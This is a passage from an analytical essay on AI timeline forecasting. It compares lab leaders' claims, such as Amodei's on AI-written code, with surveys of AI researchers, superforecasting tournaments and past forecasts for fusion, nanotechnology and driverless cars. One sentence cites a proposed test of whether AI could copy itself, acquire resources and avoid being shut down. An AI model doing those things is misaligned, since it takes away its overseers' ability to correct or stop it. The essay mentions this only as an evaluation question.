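The last row gives the most natural reading, because Amodei was answering a general question about employment and did not limit his answer to Anthropic. Redwood Research restricted the claim to Anthropic to be charitable. One commenter on jessicata's list doubted that this was charitable, since one might expect AI to write more of the code at companies that do routine, repetitive programming. The later figures support Redwood's view that the restriction was charitable, because the share of code written by AI at Anthropic was well above the average elsewhere.

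So the claim was wrong as most people would have understood it. A generalist who ignored Amodei in March 2025 and expected AI's share to stay where it was would have made a good forecast for code in general, since DX's figure was only 22 per cent in late 2025. The same forecast would have been about as bad as Amodei's for merged code at Anthropic. AI's share there had reached about 50 per cent by October, some 40 points below his forecast and more than 45 points above the starting level.

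A generalist can allow for optimism about the future, but in October 2025 Amodei was describing the current situation at his own company, and his first answer was much too favourable. Redwood Research concluded that his offhand statements deserve little trust even on simple factual questions, while Anthropic's precise written claims deserve more. The figure Anthropic published in 2026 supports giving its written claims more trust, since it was lower than the one its leaders had been giving and came with an explanation of the difference.

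The share of code is also a weak guide to how much AI speeds up the work. If an engineer writes as many lines as before and an AI adds nine more for each of them, the AI's share is 90 per cent, even if most of the added code has little value. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. With Claude writing 80 per cent of it, the rest would come to:

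8 × 20% = 1.6 times the 2024 amount

AI could therefore have come to write four-fifths of the code without people writing any less, though other tools produced some of the rest. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with AI as without it, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

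### How late the misses were

Of the leaders' missed claims, only the one about code has clearly come true since. Two other claims in jessicata's collection also came true late, although neither came from a laboratory's leader. One commentator expected a downloadable model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025, and a roughly equal one appeared in the fourth. In 2024 Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, nine months late, ignoring the condition that the model be one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

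The three signed errors are up to three months, nine months, and nine to fourteen months. The median, nine months, fits Todd's rule of thumb of up to a year. Three cases can't establish a typical error, but all three errors are far smaller than those for fusion or driverless cars. The horizons were also shorter, and the code forecast was less accurate relative to its horizon. Amodei allowed six months at most, but on the merged-code reading the forecast took about 15 to 20 months to come true. That is roughly two and a half to three times as long, close to the ratio for laser ignition.

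McLaughlin's forecast also shows that who looks right can depend on the deadline chosen. Suppose someone who, like the median AI researcher, expected a solution in about 2054 put its chance at 2 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5 per cent by the end of 2026, while McLaughlin would have said 60 and 80 per cent.

| Question | Happened? | Cautious forecaster's Brier score | McLaughlin's Brier score |
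|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the end of 2025? | No | 0.0004 | 0.36 |
| Solved by the end of 2026? | Yes | 0.90 | 0.04 |

McLaughlin's date was off by nine months, while the median researcher's was off by 28 years. But anyone who scored only the first question would have concluded that McLaughlin was exaggerating and that the cautious forecaster was nearly perfect. Sceptics tend to do better on questions with very short deadlines, even when the breakthrough is close.

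The nine-month figure leaves out predictions that have passed their date and still not come true, and those errors could turn out to be much larger. Nobody knows when AI will be smarter than any human at anything, as Musk promised for 2026. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In an older example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was working part-time at Google, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2021 software could match radiologists on some narrow tasks, but hospitals still needed them. Like Musk on driverless cars, Hinton seems to have inferred too much from performance on part of a job.

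### Dates still to come

Anthropic's most important forecast came in 2025, when the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, can use all the software available to a person doing digital work, can reason on its own for hours, days or weeks, and can interface with the physical world. A commenter on jessicata's list pointed out that this definition requires AI to do what a prizewinner could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not to make discoveries worth a Nobel Prize, which take years.

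On the length of tasks, the forecast looks reasonable. Anthropic reports that the task length METR measures has been doubling about every four months. If it was twelve hours in March 2026, three more doublings would take it to March 2027:

12 hours × 2³ = 96 hours

That is nearly two and a half working weeks, though only at 50 per cent reliability. The rest of the definition is harder to judge. AI has matched or surpassed the best people on some famous problems in mathematics, but mathematics is one discipline, and proofs are unusually easy to check. In mid-2026 Anthropic still found Claude much worse than skilled people at choosing goals and deciding which problems matter. If that remains true into the spring, the forecast will have failed on its most demanding condition.

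Amodei was less definite than his company. In the March 2025 interview, he said he expected AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in "another two years, three years, maybe four years", with 70 or 80 per cent confidence. That range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, so a critic who assesses the company in April 2027 may call its prediction wrong when Amodei's own range has only just begun. He also said that progress might stop and that people might laugh at him for ten years, a greater concession than Musk made about 2026.

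Other leaders' dates fall a little later. Altman said in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set a high standard for AGI the same year. The system would have to invent a new scientific conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough. He thought such a system was three to five years away.

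None of these dates has been public long enough for a proper test of whether it gets pushed back. In September 2026, OpenAI's date for a full AI researcher was still March 2028, as Altman had announced eleven months earlier. Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years, and by 2025 he had pushed the date back only to 2026.

Shane Legg has by far the longest record. In 2011 he told the blogger Alexander Kruel that human-level AI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. In 2025, as jessicata records, he remarked that "this now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years". His median estimate was still 2028. Over a similar period, expected dates for fusion power moved about ten years later.

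A date that stays still is a stronger claim than it appears. When years pass without the event, a forecaster who learns nothing else should move the median later. Suppose Legg's 2011 probabilities are spread evenly between the years he named. By the end of 2025 he would have expected a 38 per cent chance that AGI had already come. It had not, which leaves 62 points of probability, and only 12 of those fall before the end of 2028:

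chance of AGI by 2028, given none by 2025 = 12 ÷ 62 ≈ 19%

On the same assumption, his median would have moved to about 2039. He still said 50 per cent by 2028, so he must either have seen progress that more than made up for the lost years or have kept his old date without revising the odds. The rapid gains of the 2020s make the first explanation plausible, but the unchanged date is consistent with both.

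Legg's forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2028 will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then, so the outcome alone won't show how good a forecaster he is. His forecast can be judged only against other people's forecasts on the same question. A forecast of 10 per cent, for example, would score 0.81 if AGI arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't, with lower scores being better. For the comparison to work, the forecasters would first have to agree on what counts as AGI.

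## Superforecasters and AI specialists scored on the same questions

Generalists who discount an insider's predicted date for a breakthrough are in effect claiming to forecast better than the insider. Asking both groups the same questions and waiting for the outcomes would test that claim. The Forecasting Research Institute began such a test in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'.

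### The 2022 tournament

According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The Institute sought experts on particular threats, such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The AI experts specialized in the subject but did not necessarily work at AI laboratories.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so each group had an incentive to persuade the other. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

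By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI developments that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
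| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but both groups expected too little progress. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent gives 0.95. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored.

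The experts put two to four times as much probability on each outcome as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios to see how strongly they favour the experts' view of AI:

(21.4 ÷ 9.3) × (25 ÷ 7.2) × (43.5 ÷ 20.1) × (8.6 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 65

The four outcomes were not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and anyone who didn't foresee this was likely to be wrong on all four questions. Odds of 65 to 1 would be nearly conclusive, but they assume independence. If the four outcomes amount to a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

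The Olympiad question also favours the optimists. Participants predicted the year in which an AI would win gold, so the Institute could score the question in 2025 only because AI succeeded early. If no system had won gold by then, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have got no credit yet for their caution. Without this question, the averages are 12 per cent for the superforecasters and 30 per cent for the experts, so the experts still lead.

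### Questions outside AI

The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

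In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, where progress exceeded both groups' forecasts, and less accurate on climate technology, where it fell short of both. The results don't show whether the experts understood AI better or were simply more hopeful about technology in general and got lucky with AI.

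Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which gave knowledgeable forecasters little chance to stand out.

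Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap in accuracy between the groups. Someone using the tournament's forecasts in 2022 would therefore have gained much more by combining them than by choosing which group to trust.

### What 38 answers can't settle

The resolved questions make up only 22 per cent of the total, and all had outcomes within three years. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the tournament results don't show that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to distant questions.

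More outcomes will be known in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he has not, both groups will have nearly perfect Brier scores, less than 0.01 apart, which would tell us very little about which group understood AI better. If he has, both will have poor scores, 0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the experts.

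### AI researchers at large

Many more AI researchers have predicted dates in surveys, though without the tournament's debates or rewards for accuracy. Grace and colleagues compare surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023 of people who had published at leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey also included people who had published in one leading journal. Only 15 per cent of those contacted in 2023 took part. Public data suggested that those who answered were 61 per cent as likely to work in industry as those who didn't, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion inside the laboratories.

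| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of machines better at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that all occupations can be automated | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task barely moved for six years, then came 13 years nearer in about 14 months. Fusion researchers, by contrast, kept pushing their dates back. The AI researchers' date for automating every occupation was more erratic, moving 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of the movement is probably noise, though the drop in 2023 was statistically significant.

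The 69-year gap between the two 2023 dates makes little sense. The survey asked when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and used almost the same words for occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job. The chance that machines can do every job by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance that they can do every task, but the researchers' combined answers imply that it is lower.

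Grace and colleagues do not know why full automation seemed further off when the question was about occupations rather than tasks. The survey randomly gave people different sets of questions, and the sets differed in more than the definition. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make full automation seem further off than thinking about "every task" does. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some people thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or that some estimated when employers would use the machines, despite being told not to.

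A rough check supports the earlier date. Researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level during their time in it. Extending each person's answer at a constant speed gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years forecast for machines doing every task and far from the 93 forecast for every occupation. Most respondents also thought progress had sped up, so assuming a constant speed should give too late a date for their area. But reaching human level in one area is a much smaller achievement than doing everything.

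A generalist citing AI researchers against a laboratory leader can therefore choose either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey, depending on the question. The gap between researchers' answers to the two questions is larger than the gap between researchers and laboratory leaders.

### Real updating or an old habit

Sarma and colleagues ask whether the move to 2047 reflects evidence or the field's old habit of predicting human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. The earlier surveys are evidence that habit isn't the whole explanation. Researchers put the date about 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022, well outside that range. Their estimate fell to 24 years only in 2023, when there was a lot of new evidence about language models.

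The pattern since then is less clear. In spring 2026, the Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, again 24 years ahead. That resembles the earlier pattern, especially since the panel's definition left out physical work and so should have been easier to meet. But the panel includes economists and policy researchers, and its date assumes AGI arrives this century, so its forecast doesn't continue the same series. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

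### Milestones that came early

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks. Researchers expected the longest wait, 27 years (until 2050), for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. If the solution that Todd dates to September 2026 meets that condition, the signed error is about minus 24 years. In the December 2024 survey, researchers predicted a similar achievement in about 2054. If the two surveys are comparable, researchers moved their forecast later when the event was less than two years away.

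Other forecasts were more reasonable. Researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments and could download and improve an open language model. Agents that now complete half-day programming jobs can do both, so AI reached these milestones on time or somewhat early.

Of 18 narrow tasks that researchers had also dated in 2016, however, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Some of this was probably real slippage, but the survey method also contributed. Grace and colleagues kept every task on the list, even if AI could arguably do it already. They then averaged curves that all began on the day of the survey, so even a task AI could already do received a future date, which moved later with each survey.

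Forecasts for occupations show a similar pattern, with one exception. Researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but an earlier date for automating AI researchers, the job they knew best.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to track whether people change their minds, which surveys of different people can't show. The panel questions the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. The Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered that August and September: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fifty-eight superforecasters also took part.

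A few of the panel's questions already have outcomes, or nearly do.

| Question and when the panel answered | Experts | Superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040? (August–September 2025) | 60% | Not listed | Yes, in 2026 |
| Best score on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 (November–December 2025) | 14% | Not listed | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
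| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 (April–May 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The figure of 60 per cent by 2040 comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). If the chance was the same every year, that implied only about a 6 per cent chance by September 2026, when, by Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem.

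The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats the programming result as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress, since the panel had not expected a score of 33 per cent until 2030. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two. Three extra problems are weak evidence that experts were four years out, although the panel's other errors were in the same direction.

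Experts and superforecasters usually gave similar answers in that survey, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. By the following spring, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, while experts said 2030. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was also three years earlier.

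The superforecasters changed their minds more than the experts did. The panel twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 stands for the technology of a decade and 8 for the technology of a century. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them.

In 2022 the superforecasters were sceptical and the experts relatively optimistic, but both groups are now sceptical compared with the laboratory leaders. No published results give a separate score for laboratory insiders. The panel includes people from the leading companies, so it could provide one, but there were only 20 of them at the launch.

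### Superforecasters on their own trade

One of the panel's questions asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. On this question the superforecasters, rather than the AI experts, were the insiders. Their median date of 2028 was the earliest, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public.

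AI systems may match superforecasters even before 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically tied with the superforecasters. One ranked slightly above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often depend on judgment about one-off events. These results don't show that AI systems are better forecasters, and the comparison relies on human forecasts that were two years old.

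Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling the superforecasters bullish. Many of them picked an early date because they thought the test was easy to beat. The test includes many questions about weather, sport and financial data, and the organisers test so many systems that one may eventually pass by luck. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

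In a more direct contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

### People who expect AGI soon

No published test compares the accuracy of laboratory leaders and generalists, but one survey comes fairly close by comparing people who expect AGI soon with people who don't. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter and its social media account. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, a forecast much closer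 to those of the laboratory leaders than to those of the researchers in Grace's surveys.

| By the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 25% | 60% | 73% |
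| Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters overestimated progress on only one of the five tests, and came within about a point of the result on the mathematics test. They predicted AI progress much better than the tournament's participants had, but they were forecasting only a year ahead and already knew how quickly language models were improving.

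Within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the coming year about as accurately as those who expected them later. The latter did slightly better, but not significantly. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests matter.

The revenue forecast was the largest miss. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on outdated OpenAI revenue from August 2024. But a forecaster who started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would still have predicted $19.2 billion, about a third below the true total. Even people who expected unusually fast progress underestimated revenue.

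## What the cases share, where they differ, and how large a discount they justify

Insiders who predicted dates for fusion power, assemblers and driverless cars were usually too early. This could have several causes, and the cause matters because a prediction the insider sincerely believes needs a different correction from one exaggerated to raise money.

### Why insiders' dates tend to be early

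People who expect fast progress in a field are more likely to join it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* assumes that the date a person expects for human-level AI depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Suppose 100 students who know the same things about AI expect human-level AI in 1 to 100 years, spread evenly, and the 25 who expect it soonest become AI researchers. The researchers' median will be 13 years and the whole group's about 50, even though nobody has exaggerated.

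Predictions of human-level AI collected up to 2012 fit this explanation. AI Impacts found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. People outside AI expected it several decades later still. AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias, but acknowledges that AGI researchers' expertise could also explain why they expect AGI sooner. Nanotechnology fits too, since the two advocates whom Open Philanthropy interviewed had the shortest timelines.

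Optimism here means expecting fast change, whether or not the change is welcome. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 12.5 per cent chance of a self-sustaining space colony by 2100 and superforecasters gave 3 per cent, according to a summary by Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute. So the experts expected faster change outside AI as well. Hadshar reports that AI experts also gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, against about 2 per cent among superforecasters. People who fear a technology this much are unlikely to predict early dates out of wishful thinking, and there was little sign that forecasters match their dates to their own lifespans.

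Predictions of early dates are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts (2015) imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others have little reason to, so a reader of all ten books will find only early dates. People who compile predictions can make this bias worse. The Singularity Institute's database recorded Ray Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not his opponent's bet that none would.

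Selective publication probably distorted the record most in early AI research, where respondents to a 1972 poll gave later dates than the forecasts people remember. AI Impacts estimates that this effect shifts dates by less than a decade. It should be weaker for the heads of today's AI laboratories, because reporters ask all of them for dates and would print even a very late one.

Money is another reason to name an early date. A fusion company that promises a power plant in 2030 will find investors more easily than one that promises 2055, and a carmaker may raise its sales and share price by announcing that self-driving is a year away. People do skew their estimates to get funding. In *Practices and Attitudes of Swiss Stakeholders Regarding Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trial Funding Acquisition*, people involved in medical trials reported that many investigators deliberately underbudget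 to improve their chances of a grant. One sponsor no longer lets investigators calculate their own budgets.

That evidence is about costs. The best evidence about dates comes from fusion and cars. Some fusion companies gave earlier dates for their own plants than for the world's first plant, and Tesla's lawyers defended Musk's timetable as "corporate puffery". Neither proves that anyone knew a date was wrong. Money is also a poor explanation for Drexler's date of 2007, since he had nothing to sell.

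People are too optimistic about their own projects even when they have nothing to gain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy in 1979. A person who commits it confidently expects a project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 Canadian students to predict when they would hand in the theses they were finishing. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

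In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting. The students mostly imagined how the work would go, paid little attention to earlier projects, and blamed earlier delays on unusual events outside their control. When the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction, the bias disappeared.

Medical researchers who run clinical trials were even further off. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues surveyed 740 investigators soon after they had registered a trial. On average, the investigators gave their trials a 72 per cent chance of finishing on time, but 13 per cent of the trials with known outcomes did. Only one in six of the investigators contacted replied, but those who did were forecasting their own trials.

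The planning fallacy fits projects whose steps the builders think they know, such as the laser at Livermore. It fits Simon's 1960 forecast less well, because nobody then had a list of steps to human-level AI. Outsiders may have the opposite bias. In a study by Buehler and colleagues, people who predicted when somebody else would finish a task overestimated the time.

Builders can also change the milestone. Helion, for example, replaced "net electricity" with "electricity from fusion". This hides the missed forecast, so neither the builders nor their audience learn from it. Critics do something similar when they raise the standard for success, as Brooks arguably did when he declined to count Waymo's remotely assisted taxis against his own forecast.

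A vague milestone can also make people seem to disagree more or less than they do. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2060 as their median for "advanced AI". But Hadshar reports that in a later survey they gave only a 13 per cent chance that cheap AI able to fully replace human labour would exist by 2070. They gave a 3.8 per cent chance that, by the same date, there would be AI that would make the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a year. An insider who says "AGI" may mean any of these.

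### The cases side by side

In the table, a positive error means that insiders' dates were too early.

| Case | Error | Feedback | Funding | Physical construction | From demonstration to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, dates from 1950 to 2012 | At least +46 years for Simon's 1980 | Almost none | Grants, under threat by the early 1970s | Little beyond computers | No agreed demonstration |
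| Fusion power | +12 to +44 years for breakeven and ignition | A few large machines in a career | 29% of the 1976 plan | Very heavy | Ignition in 2022, no power plant yet |
| Molecular nanotechnology | At least +19 years for Drexler's 2007 | Almost none | Very little | Machines nobody can yet make | No demonstration |
| Self-driving cars | 0 for highway assistance, at least +9 years for driving anywhere | Constant, from test drives | Plentiful | Moderate, since cars already existed | Five years from the first solo ride to a public service |
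| AI laboratory leaders' short-range claims | Up to about +14 months for code, at least −1 year for significant discoveries | New test results every few months | Plentiful | Data centres | 90% of code on some teams in late 2025, about half of all professional code by mid-2026 |

The laboratory leaders look much better than the others, but partly because they were forecasting only a year or two ahead.

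No single column in the table accounts for the errors. A lack of money delayed fusion, but carmakers had plenty of money and were still years late. Fusion needs enormous machines, but the largest error in the table is for human-level AI, which needed little construction beyond computers. Musk named a new date nearly every year despite constant feedback. Five cases that differ in so many ways are too few to separate the causes properly.

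In most of the cases, though, insiders predicted a nearby step better than the general breakthrough they expected to follow. David Rose foresaw the expansion of fusion research, Drexler foresaw designed proteins, and Musk was right about highway driving. A laboratory's success in predicting test scores or small discoveries is therefore limited evidence for its AGI date. Self-driving cars are probably the closest match to AGI, because they also had rapid software progress, heavy investment, and a long wait between an impressive demonstration and a dependable service.

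### The argument for discounting

The case for discounting what laboratory leaders say runs as follows.

1. Insiders who dated major breakthroughs in their own fields were usually too early.
2. The main causes, such as selection, money and the planning fallacy, affect insiders in any field.
3. The leaders of AI laboratories are insiders, and they have a great deal of money at stake.
4. They have no private evidence strong enough to outweigh those causes.
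5. Generalists should therefore expect AGI later than laboratory leaders do.

Several teams in the 2022 tournament made similar arguments in their written rationales. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism", and that people should take their forecasts "with a grain of salt, as should all expert forecasts". Another mentioned "previous bold claims on impending AGI", such as Kurzweil's. A third called past technology predictions "excessively optimistic" in general but added that this was "not always the case". A fourth compared AI with driverless cars, where about 90 per cent of the problem had taken about 10 per cent of the work. These rationales summarised whole teams' discussions, so some of the points may have come from experts.

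Hadshar also quotes a team that drew a different lesson. It thought it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people who had studied the subject for a long time, and it too cited Kurzweil as an example.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked further into the disagreement in the spring of 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The two groups spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One sceptic, identified in the study as James, said that AGI "is much harder than experts think, and will take longer". Another, Ash, said "it takes longer than people often think to adopt a completely new functionality".

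These sceptics gave a median 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried experts gave 88 per cent. Yet the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the experts expected it in 2045. The sceptics thought that important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might be slow to use what laboratories had built. Much of their discount therefore applies to how quickly capable AI would change the world once it existed. The two groups may also have expected capable AI at different times, such as 2035 and 2080, which a forecast for 2100 wouldn't show.

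A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* offered another reason to side with the generalists. The reader argued that superforecasters lose little by changing their minds, whereas AI safety workers would be among the most important people in history if their fears were justified. The same could apply to laboratory leaders who believe they are about to build AGI. But superforecasters have reputations for caution, so they may not be neutral either.

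The claim that insiders usually predict breakthroughs too early depends heavily on famous failures. In the study of long-range forecasts that Muehlhauser commissioned, the events that did happen came, on average, about a year sooner than forecast. Even if all the premises are true, they support only a later date and don't show whether it should be two years later or twenty.

### What insiders can say in reply

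Lab insiders can reply that they have seen results outsiders haven't, because they test models before release and know which experiments have just begun to work. AI Impacts similarly argues that if bias doesn't explain why AGI researchers predict early dates, they must have extra information, and other people should find out what it is.

Unpublished results are most useful for forecasting near dates. If a laboratory's best model is six months ahead of the one it sells, its staff know roughly what everyone else will know in six months. This could justify a different forecast for next year, but it can explain a twenty-year gap between their forecasts and those of generalists only if the secret results are extraordinary. In that case, generalists should keep moving their dates much earlier as laboratories publish. Their dates have moved some way, with superforecasters' median going from 2060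 in 2022 to 2047 in 2026, though the definition changed between the two surveys.

Private knowledge also doesn't guarantee an accurate date. The clinical investigators knew more about their own trials than anyone else did, but their forecasts of finishing on time had an average Brier score of 0.52, about twice as bad as answering 50 per cent every time. Benjamin and colleagues calculated that someone who knew nothing about a trial and gave the 27 per cent rate at which similar trials finished on time would have scored 0.14. Amodei likewise overstated how much of his own company's code AI was already writing.

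A better reply is that AI forecasters now get frequent, measurable feedback, which the early AI researchers and Drexler lacked. New models take the same tests every few months, so a forecaster can find out within a year whether a prediction was right. About half of the survey that Epoch AI scored covered performance on tests related to AI research, and the forecasts were fairly close.

However, feedback helps only if people use it. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected, yet they still expected the next one to go well. Laboratories have an advantage because outsiders publish the labs' test results, which makes a failure harder to explain away.

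The feedback may also reveal little about whose long-term forecasts are right. Participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between sceptics and worried experts about the risk of catastrophe. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate of the risk and a typical worried expert's from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The study was not about dates, but people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may also agree on next year's test scores.

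Insiders can also dispute the choice of reference class. Fusion power, molecular assemblers and cars that drive anywhere suggest that breakthroughs hardly ever arrive by the predicted date. But about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts about computers and communication came true by the end of the century. A generalist will therefore start with a much lower probability for AGI if they compare it with fusion than if they compare it with computing.

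Wesley, one of the worried experts in Rosenberg's study, said that "different reference classes point to different priors", and thought this should make people doubt very confident starting points. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering new evidence. Others in the group said that AI would change the world so much that base rates were little help. That goes too far and is easier to answer than Wesley's point, because people have said the same of technologies that turned out to be ordinary.

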